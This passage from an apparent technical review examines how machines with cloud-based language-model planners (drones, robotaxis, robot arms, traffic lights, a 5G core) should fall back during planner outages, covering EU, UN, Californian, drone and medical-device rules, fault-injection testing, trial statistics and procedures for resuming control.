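The same paper adapted AESOP for its driving tests. On 160 routes, the driving software succeeded 63.8% of the time alone, 48.8% with the adapted AESOP and 83.8% with AutoAgent0. The paper suggests that AESOP intervened too often and kept the car from making progress. When AESOP could also use AutoAgent0's list of manoeuvres, its success rate rose to 61.3%. This suggests that a machine that can only choose among stopping places will often stop before finishing its task. The results don't contradict AESOP's 100% in the original simulation, because that simulation measured whether the drone reached the region the model had chosen, while the driving test measured whether the car finished its route. The adaptation also came from the developers of a competing system.

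### Handing over to a simpler planner

If the main model goes offline, a smaller one may be able to take its place. *AutoAgent0* provides evidence from repeating its tests with three models. The car succeeded on 83.4% of routes with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, with 14.5 and 12.5 collisions per 100 routes respectively. With Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model that a vehicle's own computer might be able to run, it succeeded on 80.5% of routes and had 21 collisions per 100.

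The small model therefore kept most of the extra successes, but the car had more than four times as many collisions as the version that simply braked. It had as many collisions as the version that chose manoeuvres at random, although it completed more routes. On one blocked road, the small model switched between creeping forward and swerving while repeatedly misjudging how the other vehicle was moving, and the car hit something and ran out of time. The larger models also misread scenes, but they were better at correcting themselves after a failed attempt.

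A designer who looked only at completed routes would probably approve the substitute, but given its collisions, it should perhaps have a narrower role, such as choosing between checked stopping places. Random choice did worse than braking on both measures, so using a substitute that can't interpret the scene can be worse than having none.

The handover is easier if the language model never made the moment-to-moment decisions. The traffic-light system in *SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) works this way. An operator types an instruction, such as a request to help an ambulance through a junction. The language model turns it into a *priority vector*, a list of numbers that represents how much each objective matters. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, uses these priorities along with queue lengths, waiting times and the previous signal to choose the next signal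 from eight combinations of lights.

In simulations of four junctions based on Kolkata traffic, SIGMA reduced queues and waiting times, including for emergency vehicles, compared with fixed timings and two other kinds of controller. Payra and colleagues also report that SIGMA's performance declines gradually when the language model fails. This is plausible because the controller can still measure traffic and change the lights, much as the solar telescope's rule-based scheduler can still run the instrument.

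When the model goes offline, the controller can't interpret new instructions and may be left with an old one. Suppose the model gives a northbound ambulance priority and then goes offline. If nothing cancels the priority, the lights could keep favouring northbound traffic long after the ambulance has passed, and delay another ambulance coming from the east. Each priority vector therefore needs an expiry, after which the controller returns to ordinary settings.

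A test can reveal this only if the model fails partway through a run, because otherwise the controller never has to take over a half-finished instruction. If the test simulates failures independently at each junction, it also leaves out the most likely kind of cloud outage, in which every junction loses the model at once while the ambulance still has several to cross.

Operators could cover both situations with a short menu of priority vectors that engineers have prepared and tested. From this menu, an operator can choose "ambulance from the east" or cancel the old instruction without a language model. The menu should run on the traffic authority's own equipment so that it stays available when the cloud service is down.

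## What the rules require of machines, road vehicles, drones and medical devices

A designer who has chosen a fallback policy still has to check that the law allows it. Most of the relevant rules cover the whole machine and don't mention language models, so an LLM planner counts as control software. Many of them cover a lost radio link but not a model that crashes while the link still works.

### Machines: from an automatic stop to a safe outcome

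In December 2026, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still governed industrial robots and other machinery in the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. The regulation excludes most road vehicles, and it leaves aircraft to aviation law where that law covers the same hazards.

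The old directive requires a machine controlled without a cable to stop automatically when it doesn't receive the correct control signals. Under the new regulation, a failed wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, but the maker can decide how to prevent one. A robot arm holding a hot pan could therefore finish putting it down if the maker can show that this is safer than stopping in place.

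Annex III of the regulation, which contains the safety requirements, applies the same test to faults in the control system's hardware or logic, and to any interruption of the power supply or network. It also covers the moment when the connection comes back. During all of these events:

- The machine must not start unexpectedly.
- Its settings must not change in an uncontrolled way that could be dangerous.
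- It must not drop or throw anything it is holding.
- Nothing may prevent it from stopping once it has received a stop command.
- Its protective devices must keep working or give a stop command.

The rule on stop commands could affect plans that arrive late. In the earlier example of a committed trajectory, the drone could use a new leg that arrived after braking had begun. If a factory robot did the same, its maker might have to show that the braking was part of the plan and not a stop command that the new plan had overridden.

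The regulation is stricter about mobile machines that a person drives by remote control. They must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if the software detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal (a heartbeat) arrives within a set time. Because the machine must stop immediately, it is not allowed to finish the plan.

A robot with a cloud-based LLM planner probably doesn't fall under that rule, because the regulation defines a driver as an operator, meaning a person. It fits better under *autonomous mobile machinery*, which must perform its essential safety functions without constant human involvement. Depending on the risk assessment, such a machine must work inside a protected zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. Its control system must also perform the safety functions itself, so a manufacturer can't run the only collision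 check on the planner's server.

Some autonomous machines need a remote supervisor who can stop them, start them or send them to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this supervisory function is inactive. A network fault that cuts off both the planner and the supervisor could therefore end the robot's permission to continue, even if its plan is still valid. The regulation describes the supervision as "non permanent", so a short gap may be acceptable, but it sets no time limit. A cautious designer would ask the assessor before relying on such a gap.

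The maker must assess the risks, document the design and declare that the machine meets the requirements. An outside body must take part if the machine uses self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function. It is debatable whether a language model that no longer learns after release counts as self-evolving. A maker can mostly avoid the question by giving safety functions to a simple checker and execution monitor, and using the model only to propose plans.

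The record-keeping requirements are also useful after an outage. For software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour, the maker must make it possible to record safety-related decisions and must keep the data for a year. An unsupervised machine must also give a sound or light warning if a fault could endanger people. A robot that stops in a corridor because its planner is offline may need such a warning.

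### Road vehicles: where the car has to stop

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, sets one of the most specific fallback rules for cars. It covers systems that drive on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. If that person doesn't respond to a request to take over within 10 seconds, the car must slow to a standstill, normally decelerating at no more than 4 m/s². It may start slowing sooner after a severe failure. The original version kept the car in its lane, but later amendments also allow lane changes.

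Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the EU's rules for fully driverless vehicles, which can't rely on a person in the driving seat. It uses the same normal braking limit but requires the car to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. The car may therefore continue for a while to reach a better place to stop, but the regulation doesn't clearly allow it to finish the trip. The manufacturer still has to work out which place is safest.

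A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was close to taking effect in December 2026. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted it on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. It becomes binding six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. A country can accept the regulation but postpone applying it. The United States and China don't belong to the agreement behind the regulation, but the forum has prepared a parallel technical regulation for such countries.

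The draft covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation. It relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough. UN News (2026) reports that makers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, have their safety management audited, and meet credibility criteria for their tests, including simulations. They must also monitor and report on the vehicles' performance on the road. For an LLM planner, the safety case would have to cover outages, including one that affects a whole fleet.

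Late in the process, a proposed amendment to a table in the draft replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The new phrase seems more modest, because a car that stops in a live lane may have reduced its risk without making it as low as possible. Smith's complaint about pauses in active lanes was partly about this distinction. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes, with examples, how systems should perform during failures. That guidance may matter as much to designers as the regulation, because "unreasonable risk" leaves so much to judgement.

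### California after the blackout, and China after Wuhan

California's Vehicle Code requires an automated car to be able to come to a complete stop if its technology fails and nobody takes over, but it does not specify when or where the car should stop.

The state's vehicle department adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, four months after the San Francisco blackout. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that bear on stopped fleets:

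- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. During the blackout, dispatchers spent far longer than that on hold.
- Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars. A company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message.
- Companies must report when their vehicles become immobilised.
- Remote staff must meet standards for training and qualifications.
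- The department can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars operate.

Some of these rules took effect at once, and the department is phasing in the others.

The rule on emergency areas causes a problem for a fleet whose safe state is to stop and wait. Suppose a fire crew closes four blocks while a cloud-based planner is offline and 20 cars are stopped inside the area. The company can send the order to leave within two minutes, but the cars can't leave unless they can find a way out without the planner. They therefore need an onboard route finder or prepared exit routes, even if they normally respond to an outage by stopping.

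It is hard to tell how much the blackout influenced these rules. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the department had begun consulting on them in April 2025. One round of changes closed for comment two days before the blackout, and another opened on 21 January 2026, a month after it. The emergency areas can't have originated with the blackout either, because they implement a state law from 2024. Immediately after the blackout, the Cyprus Mail quoted two experts, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, who wanted operators whose fleets passed a certain size to meet extra permit requirements showing that they could handle large-scale failures. The department's new power to limit fleet size comes close to this, but it restricts fleets rather than requiring every large fleet to pass a test.

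To get a permit, a company has to prepare a safety case and test with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles. The department can revoke the permit if operation poses an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Two companies could therefore defend opposite responses to the same outage, and the department would have to judge each on its evidence.

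In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that regulators cited trouble with closed lanes and construction zones, and a car that tried to pass a police vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country and recalled its cars for a software update, which also covers junctions where a person directs traffic. The regulator restricted where the cars could drive and left the company to correct how they behaved. No published evidence connects these incidents to a planner outage, but the police incident shows the danger of continuing an ordinary driving plan when an officer has temporarily changed the rules of the road.

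China suspended autonomous driving permits in response to the Wuhan stoppage, The Star reported in late April. A suspension can limit how many cars are exposed to another failure, but it doesn't settle whether a robotaxi that loses its cloud service should stop in its lane. Trial guidelines from China's transport ministry had already required at least one remote safety worker for every three fully driverless taxis. At that ratio, if a whole fleet stops at once, two of every three cars have to wait even if each worker starts on a car immediately.

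### Drones: recover the link or end the flight

In the United States, the main rule on long-distance drone flights, Part 108, was still a proposal in early December 2026. It would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, most of which now need individual approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the proposal in August 2025, and the law gave it until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the White House had been reviewing the text since July.

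The proposal leaves much of the technical detail to industry standards. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, manufacturers would develop and test their aircraft against these standards and set each aircraft's operating limits. Lower-risk operators would need a permit, and higher-risk operators a certificate. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* adds that operators would have to ensure communications coverage, particularly for when the link fails. The rule isn't final, so a drone that meets the current draft might not meet the final version.

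A disputed part of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to Part 108 drones in some circumstances, but not near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. A drone in those places couldn't rely on the other aircraft to give way. If it is to continue without its planner, its software for detecting and avoiding traffic must work during the outage, or its approved route must stay out of those areas.

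EU Delegated Regulation 2019/945, already in force, requires most small drones in classes C1 to C3 to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost command link. If recovery fails, the drone must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air and on the ground. Hovering, flying home or continuing towards better coverage might each meet the recovery requirement, if the manufacturer can show that the response is predictable. Finishing the whole inspection without a link is harder to justify as an attempt to recover it.

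The inspection drone's longer flights would usually need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. Under SORA, the method European authorities generally use, no probable failure of the drone, or of an external system supporting it, should take the drone outside the airspace the operator planned. A cloud-based planner is plausibly such an external system. In the whole-route setting, the operator could include the route and both pads in that airspace, and the drone could then continue to either pad. A straight flight home might cross the boundary and break the rule, although many people would consider it more cautious.

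The lost-link rule for small drones doesn't cover an LLM planner that stops running while the pilot's radio still works, so a drone that meets the rule still needs a timer on its plans.

### Insulin pumps: returning to an older plan

A third response, used in medical devices, is to return to a simpler plan that a person approved earlier. An automated insulin system measures glucose every few minutes and adjusts the pump's delivery. These systems normally use conventional control software rather than a language model, but they have the same problem when the readings stop or the controller fails.

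Neither stopping insulin nor repeating the controller's last command is safe for long. Someone with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours. Repeating the last command can cause low blood sugar. As an illustration, suppose a patient's usual rate is 0.8 units an hour, and the controller has raised it to 2 units to bring down a high reading of 10 mmol/L. If the readings stop and the pump holds that rate for three hours, it delivers 3.6 units more than usual. If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 2 mmol/L, the extra insulin could eventually lower it to 2.8 mmol/L, well below the usual threshold of 3.9 for low blood sugar.

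Medtronic's MiniMed 670G pump avoids both errors by falling back in steps. If it loses its sensor readings, it delivers a fixed rate, based on the patient's recent needs, for up to 90 minutes. It then returns to manual mode and follows hourly rates that the patient and clinician set in advance. These rates are less precise than automatic control, but they were designed for use without continuous readings and stay valid for much longer than the controller's last adjustment.

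IEC 60601-1-10, published in 2007 and amended in 2013 and 2020, is the international standard for medical devices that adjust treatment automatically. It calls the state the device switches to a *fallback mode*. The maker has to choose this mode through risk analysis and show that the switch into it is safe. The standard doesn't prescribe one mode for every device, because a default that is safe for an insulin pump could be fatal in a ventilator.

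US rules for pumps that accept commands from a separate controller (21 CFR 880.5730) are more explicit about lost communication. The maker must ensure that safe therapy continues when communication fails and when it returns. Tests must also show that the pump correctly handles events during the gap, such as a blocked tube or a command that never arrived. Makers of LLM-planned machines could adopt the same test, since a plan sent just before an outage may arrive incomplete.

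### Backup plans in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Makers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require such plans. Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to specifying a safe state, because the people overseeing a system must, where appropriate, be able to interrupt it so that it halts safely.

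These duties didn't yet apply in December 2026. Amendments that took effect in July moved the main dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including safety components in road traffic management. A system like SIGMA, in which a language model sets priorities for traffic lights, might fall into that group. The later date is for AI in certain regulated products. The Act leaves cars and drones largely to their own sector laws, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly.

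### Where the maker chooses the policy

The table separates rules that prescribe a response, such as stopping when the signal disappears, from rules that prescribe only an outcome, such as avoiding hazardous situations. An assessor can easily test whether a machine stops. Showing that it avoids hazardous situations takes much more evidence, and the maker may need a risk comparison, a plan expiry and a tested backup manoeuvre. But an outcome rule lets the maker choose the response that suits the machine.

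| Rule and status in December 2026 | Required after a failure | Can the machine continue? | What the maker must show | Who chooses the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Directive, until 19 January 2027 | Automatic stop if wireless control signals are lost | No, under wireless control | Conformity with the safety requirements | The rule |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | No hazardous situation | Yes, if safe and any required supervision is active | Risk assessment and technical documents | The maker, except for remote-controlled mobile machines, which must stop |
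| UN Regulation 157, in force | Standstill if the driver doesn't take over | Only while stopping | Tests for type approval | Mostly the rule |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles, in force | Standstill in the safest possible place | As far as that place | Tests and safety documents | The rule sets the stop, the maker the place |
| UN draft Regulation 185, not yet in force | No unreasonable risk | Depends on the safety case | Safety case, audit, credible tests and monitoring | Largely the maker |
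| California's driverless rules, adopted and partly phased in | Ability to stop, and to leave closed emergency areas | Not expressly barred | Test mileage and a safety case | Largely the maker, within permit limits |
| US Part 108, proposed | Depends on the final rule and standards | Not settled | Tests against industry standards | Not settled |
| EU drone rules, in force | Recover the link or end the flight safely; on authorised flights, stay in the planned airspace | Yes, within those limits | Predictable lost-link response, or a risk assessment | Largely the maker or operator |
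| IEC 60601-1-10, current standard, and US pump rules, in force | Safe fallback mode; for pumps, safe therapy | Yes, often on a pre-set programme | Risk analysis and tests of lost communication | The maker |
| EU AI Act, Article 15, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience to errors and faults | Not specified | Conformity with the high-risk requirements | The maker |

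## Testing the fallback and resuming after an outage

A maker can't rely on real outages to test a fallback, because outages are rare on any one machine and often happen at dangerous moments. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents, makes the same argument for *fault injection*, in which testers deliberately cause a fault and record what the system does.

### Six kinds of fault

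In the basic test, testers cut off the planner in every phase of the task. For the inspection drone, these include waiting on the pad, climbing, cruising, hovering to inspect and approaching the pad. In the short-leg setting, testers should also cut off the planner just before and just after the checker approves a new leg, and while the drone is above the railway line. As with the SIGMA traffic lights, the outage has to begin partway through a task.

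Testers should write down the expected safe state for each phase before the flight. They should then repeat the test with other faults:

| Fault | Expected behaviour | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the planner in each phase | The drone reaches the safe state listed for that phase | It passes its last braking point at full speed, or stops above the railway |
| Slow answers | It uses an answer only if the answer meets the planner deadline and passes the check | It follows a plan based on an old image, or stops although answers are arriving in time |
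| Malformed plans | It rejects them, keeps its current plan and treats the answers as missing | It carries out the readable part of a plan, or keeps asking until its path runs out |
| Repeated disconnection | It enters the fallback once and stays there until the planner is stable | It switches back and forth, or each reconnection resets the outage timer |
| An answer after the fallback has begun | It ignores the answer, or checks it against its present position and speed | It turns back towards the old path, or carries out a command twice |
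| Loss across a whole fleet | Every drone reaches a place where it can wait | Drones queue for a pad longer than they can hover |

The length of each outage matters too. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), a study of failures in tools that language models call, uses permanent, transient and intermittent faults. For the drone, a permanent outage tests whether it can hold its last safe state, and a transient one tests how it resumes. An intermittent fault is the most likely to make the drone switch repeatedly in and out of its fallback.

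*ReliabilityBench* (2026) also records whether a retry can fix each fault. A retry may succeed after a dropped connection, but it won't help if the provider has suspended the operator's account. In that case, the drone should skip its retries and start the fallback.

According to Conductor's documentation, a request may still be in progress after it times out, so a retry can make a tool repeat an action. If the command "fly 5 m forward" is repeated, the drone flies 10 m. A command that gives a destination is safer to repeat. Tests should therefore include duplicate answers as well as late ones.

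To compare stopping with continuing, testers should give both policies the same outages at the same points. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this by using the same stored random seeds to generate faults for every method. It tests wrong but plausible outputs separately because they produce no error. On the drone, testers could send several bad plans just before an outage and check that recently approved plans expire early.

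The fleet test has to cut off the service that all the machines share. Testers can simulate a hundred drones with the site's actual pads and recovery crew, then repeat a smaller version with real aircraft. They should also test what happens when the service returns, because a hundred drones requesting new plans at once could overload it again.

### Faults in the test itself

A robot can pass a fault test without doing anything difficult. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, tested a simulated robot arm that used the language model Llama-3 to plan how to pick up and place a block. In 15 runs with corrupted plans, the software's format check rejected the plan every time. The arm never completed the task, but it never broke a safety rule. These runs are good evidence that the format check worked but weak evidence about the fallback, because the arm hadn't started to move when the plan was rejected.

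Joy's pilot tests also ran into real outages. All 99 attempts to use OpenAI's models failed before the simulation began, mostly because of network errors or an exhausted quota. These failures show how easily a planner can be unavailable, but not what the arm would have done if the planner had failed while the arm was holding the block.

The test program may also produce a different fault from the one the testers chose. Joy requested sensor delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but every delay was half a second because the program stored no older observations. At the lowest setting for corrupted plans, Joy's formula gives a 46% chance of corruption, yet all five runs failed. If the program randomly decided once per run whether to corrupt the plan, that would happen only about 2% of the time, so the program may have corrupted more plans than intended.

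*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out sales tax, reports a similar problem. The program used to force timeouts had a defect, so the researchers had to replace that set of runs. Testers should therefore log when each fault actually began and what the machine received.

### Measuring safety and usefulness together

Five measures cover most of what a designer needs to know:

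- Time to safe state runs from the start of the fault, not from its detection, to the moment the machine reaches a state it can hold. Testers should report the slowest runs as well as the average, and how much checked path remained.
- Collisions and limit violations include breaches that cause no damage, such as flying too close to a worker.
- The share of approved plans completed safely counts only plans that the machine finished without such a breach.
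- False activations are fallbacks that began although a usable plan would have arrived in time. Testers have to measure these during normal operation.
- Fallback frequency shows how often the machine used each response, such as each rung of the fallback ladder.

A small false-activation rate can still mean frequent interruptions. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, 0.4% of decisions that used a nearby server missed a 300-millisecond limit. A robot making six decisions a second would miss the limit about every 40 seconds. It could continue with its onboard software, but if it stopped after every miss, it would get little done.

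A low collision rate is not enough to show that a fallback works, because a robot that never moves has no collisions. The same paper includes a simulated robot that chose at random among the actions its safety checks allowed. It collided in 7% of trials but completed only 31% of its tasks. A robot with a learned ranking of actions but no safety checks collided in 9% of trials and completed 59% of its tasks. Collision counts also leave out harm to others, such as the delay when a stopped robotaxi blocks an ambulance.

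*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* combines safety and usefulness in one figure:

safe-success rate = trials completed without an unacceptable violation ÷ all trials

Suppose two drones each face 100 test outages. One lands immediately every time and never endangers anyone, but completes no inspections, so its safe-success rate is 0%. The other completes 80 inspections safely, lands early 19 times and once flies dangerously close to a worker. Its safe-success rate is 80%, but that one flight may make its policy unacceptable. The designer should set a limit on unsafe outcomes, then use the safe-success rate to compare the policies that meet it.

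The paper also recommends separating justified interruptions from unnecessary ones. Landing early because of a crane in the corridor counts as a success for the monitor, but landing early because of a shadow does not.

### What 300 trials without a failure can show

Suppose the fallback works in all 300 test outages. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

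p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If none of 300 trials fails, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If one of the 300 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

Small tests leave the success rate much less certain. In several of Joy's settings, the arm succeeded in all five runs, which gives a 95% interval of 56.6% to 100%.

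The 1% is a failure rate per outage, not per flight. If a provider incident occurs in one of every 800 ten-minute flights, as estimated earlier, the fallback would fail at most once in about 80,000 flights. A fleet making 100 flights a day would take a little over two years to fly that many.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. In one of Joy's tests, all five runs at each setting produced the same placement error, because the block's position, the model's answers and the simulated physics didn't vary. Five such runs provide little more evidence than one. The VAT study ran each of its 40 cases five times and calculated its uncertainty by case. If the drone's 300 trials were 60 scenes, each repeated five times with identical results, the upper bound would be about 5%.

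An overall figure can also hide a weak phase. If testers divide 300 trials equally among six phases, each phase has only 50 trials and an upper bound of about 6%.

Even 300 independent trials don't cover conditions that testers left out. If nobody tested in rain or with the heavier camera, the 1% bound doesn't apply to those flights. It also doesn't apply to a new version of the software, to a fleet-wide outage if only single drones were tested, or to false activations during normal operation. The bound counts all failures equally, whether the drone scratches a rotor or injures someone.

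### Returning control to the planner

A machine in a safe state shouldn't start moving just because its connection has returned. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that it should resume only once the problem is resolved and its authority to act has been renewed. For the inspection drone, the order could be as follows:

1. Confirm that the connection is stable. The drone sends realistic planning requests and waits for several valid answers in a row. Heartbeats alone aren't enough.
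2. Discard late answers. The drone deletes every answer to a request it sent before it reached the safe state. Numbering the requests makes this easy.
3. Observe the scene afresh. The drone takes new images and measures its position again.
4. Recheck the assumptions. The battery is lower than before, the wind may have changed, and the site may have reopened to the public.
5. Obtain new approval. The planner writes a plan from the drone's present position, and the checker or a person approves it, even if the route is the same as before.
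6. Restart at reduced speed or scope. At 4 m/s, the short-leg drone has more than twice as long to deal with another outage as it has at 8 m/s.

The returning planner also needs a record of what happened while it was offline. Ramos Silva and Burke found that their models had trouble with multi-step missions, partly because the models had to keep track of the starting point and remaining legs themselves. When a model supervised the long survey that a script had completed, six of nine trials failed. They conclude that the component that stores the mission's state should also report the mission's progress. On the drone, that component should be software that keeps running during an outage.

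*Know When to Escalate* (Zhang, Xiang and Fleming, 2026) describes a shared memory for handovers between a small local model and a larger one in the cloud. The memory stores recent actions and their results, completed steps and unresolved failures, but excludes actions that a model proposed and the robot didn't carry out. This exclusion would prevent a returning planner from treating a planned leg of a drone's flight as completed.

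### Requiring several successes

The solar telescope returns to its cloud model after one successful call, but a moving machine should require more than one. Suppose a faulty service randomly fails to answer half of its calls, and the drone sends a call every two seconds. The drone treats the planner as offline after three misses in a row, which happens after 14 calls on average. If one success restores the planner, the drone returns to it after two more calls on average, so it enters the fallback about every 32 seconds.

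If each call succeeds with probability p, the average number of calls needed for n successes in a row is:

(1 − pⁿ) / (pⁿ(1 − p))

At p = 0.5, five successes in a row take 62 calls on average, so the drone now enters the fallback only about every two and a half minutes. If the service fails on every second call, it never produces five in a row, and the drone stays in its safe state.

Waiting for five successful calls in a row instead of one adds little delay once the service has recovered. If 95% of calls succeed, five in a row take about 12 seconds on average, compared with about 2 seconds for one. The extra ten seconds fit easily into a seven-minute hover. Spending them on unprepared ground adds as much risk as one second of flight without the planner, according to the earlier illustrative figures. The delay matters more for a car stopped in a motorway lane, but setting off and stopping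 again is also riskier there.

Zhang and colleagues use two thresholds for a similar purpose. A critic, which in the main tests was the local model with a different prompt, scores how reliable the local model seems. The cloud model takes over when the score falls to the lower threshold, and the local model regains control only when the score reaches the higher one. On 120 simulated household tasks, the robot succeeded 92.5% of the time, about the same as with the cloud model alone, and its median time between actions was 0.8 seconds instead of 4.6. But the cloud service was available throughout the tests, and the published procedure sets no time limit for the cloud model's answers, so the robot could wait indefinitely during an outage.

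The drone also needs a limit on attempts to resume. For example, it could land and wait for a person after a third outage in one flight.

### A live test on a 5G core

A *5G core* is the software that registers phones on a mobile network and sets up their data sessions. In *Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner*, Pandey and Küpper (2026) connected a language model to a working core in a laboratory. The model had to decide when to move some of the core's work to small separate programs, called handlers, so that an operator could add capacity only where the network was busy.

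The system makes each decision in four steps:

1. Ordinary software reads the core's logs and calculates how busy each part is.
2. A set of fixed rules chooses a mode, which limits how many handlers the model may activate.
3. The language model, GPT-5.4-mini, chooses an intent, such as handling a surge in new sessions, and a set of handlers.
4. A *validator* removes any handler that the intent doesn't permit.

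If the model doesn't answer or its plan is unreadable, a deterministic fallback acts as a simpler planner and activates every handler that the mode allows. This uses more computing capacity than necessary but keeps the system running.

Pandey and Küpper first tested two models without these controls, giving them the rules in the prompt but not enforcing them. In 13 of 44 ordinary calls, the models chose handlers that didn't match their stated intent. The required output format caught none of these errors because it checked each field separately. A stricter format that listed the permitted combinations would have excluded all 13. The models made no such errors in 24 calls with deliberately extreme inputs, so testers should include borderline ordinary cases as well as attacks.

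The main live test had 63 runs, and the 33 that used the model produced 34 decisions. In 33 of those decisions, the model returned a permitted plan that the validator didn't need to change. In the other, the software's access key was missing, so the fallback took over and the system kept running. In a separate live test of 20 decisions, the model broke a rule once when nothing enforced the rules.

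The model made no violations in 33 plans, so the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 9%. If the model had proposed a forbidden handler, the validator would have removed it, because the validator works the same way whatever the model proposes. The evidence for the fallback is much weaker, because it comes from a single accidental outage. The fallback worked, but one success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%.

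The model took a median of about 3 seconds to answer, and decisions were typically 40 seconds apart, which gave it far more time than a fast drone's planner would have. The live test also routed artificial events and never reconfigured the core. In ten further decisions, the system started and stopped real handler programs within 4.2 seconds, but the programs were placeholders that carried no traffic. A setup error in an earlier set of 90 runs caused the core to reject every data session, so Pandey and Küpper corrected it and repeated the test.

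A permitted plan could also be wrong. When Pandey and Küpper supplied corrupted measurements, all 30 plans had the correct format, but six activated handlers without good reason. On ten new situations, the models matched the researchers' preferred choice in only five or six. A simple two-part rule derived from the model's earlier choices matched in seven. The researchers suggest that the model may be more useful for writing such a rule than for running the network, which would remove the outage problem.

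The system also switched modes rapidly in the 20-decision test, changing in 10 of 19 consecutive pairs of decisions. When Pandey and Küpper replayed the data with a rule that delayed each change until a second observation supported it, nine of the ten switches disappeared. They haven't yet tried the rule live. At the usual interval, it would delay a change by about 40 seconds, which is acceptable for planning network capacity. On a moving machine, the delay should apply only to the return to the planner, because the machine would use up its remaining path while waiting to fall back.

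To test the fallback properly, Pandey and Küpper could deliberately remove the access key in every mode and during changes of mode, until they had several hundred independent outages. For each outage, they would need to check whether the system kept running and whether the fallback's choice was suitable.

### What an assessor should ask for

Whatever the fallback policy, an assessor needs the exact versions of the hardware, software and model, and the conditions under which the maker claims the fallback is safe. The fault logs should record what fault testers injected, when it began and what the machine did. The results should include the number of independent trials in each phase and cover tests of resuming after an outage. The maker should also list the changes that require new tests, such as a replacement model or a heavier camera.

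The rest of the evidence depends on the policy:

| Policy | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Move to a safe state now | Stopping distances at full speed and with the heaviest load; how long the machine can hold the state, and what it does afterwards; false activations per hour; effects on other people, such as blocked roads |
| Continue the approved plan | The plan's assumptions and how the execution monitor tests each one; the calculation behind the plan expiry; tests in which an assumption fails during the outage; the share of plans completed safely |
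| Continue to the next safe stopping point | A map showing a reachable stopping point from every part of the route; tests from the worst position between two points; the number of machines each point can hold |
| Hand over to a simpler planner | The situations it can handle, and how the software recognises others; tests on new scenes; a test with the failed service fully disconnected; the response if the simpler planner fails too |

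A maker may also cite months of service without an accident as evidence. The assessor should ask how many planner outages occurred in that time. At one outage per 800 flights, 8,000 flights would include about ten outages. If the fallback succeeded in all ten, the upper bound on the fallback's failure rate would still be about 26%.
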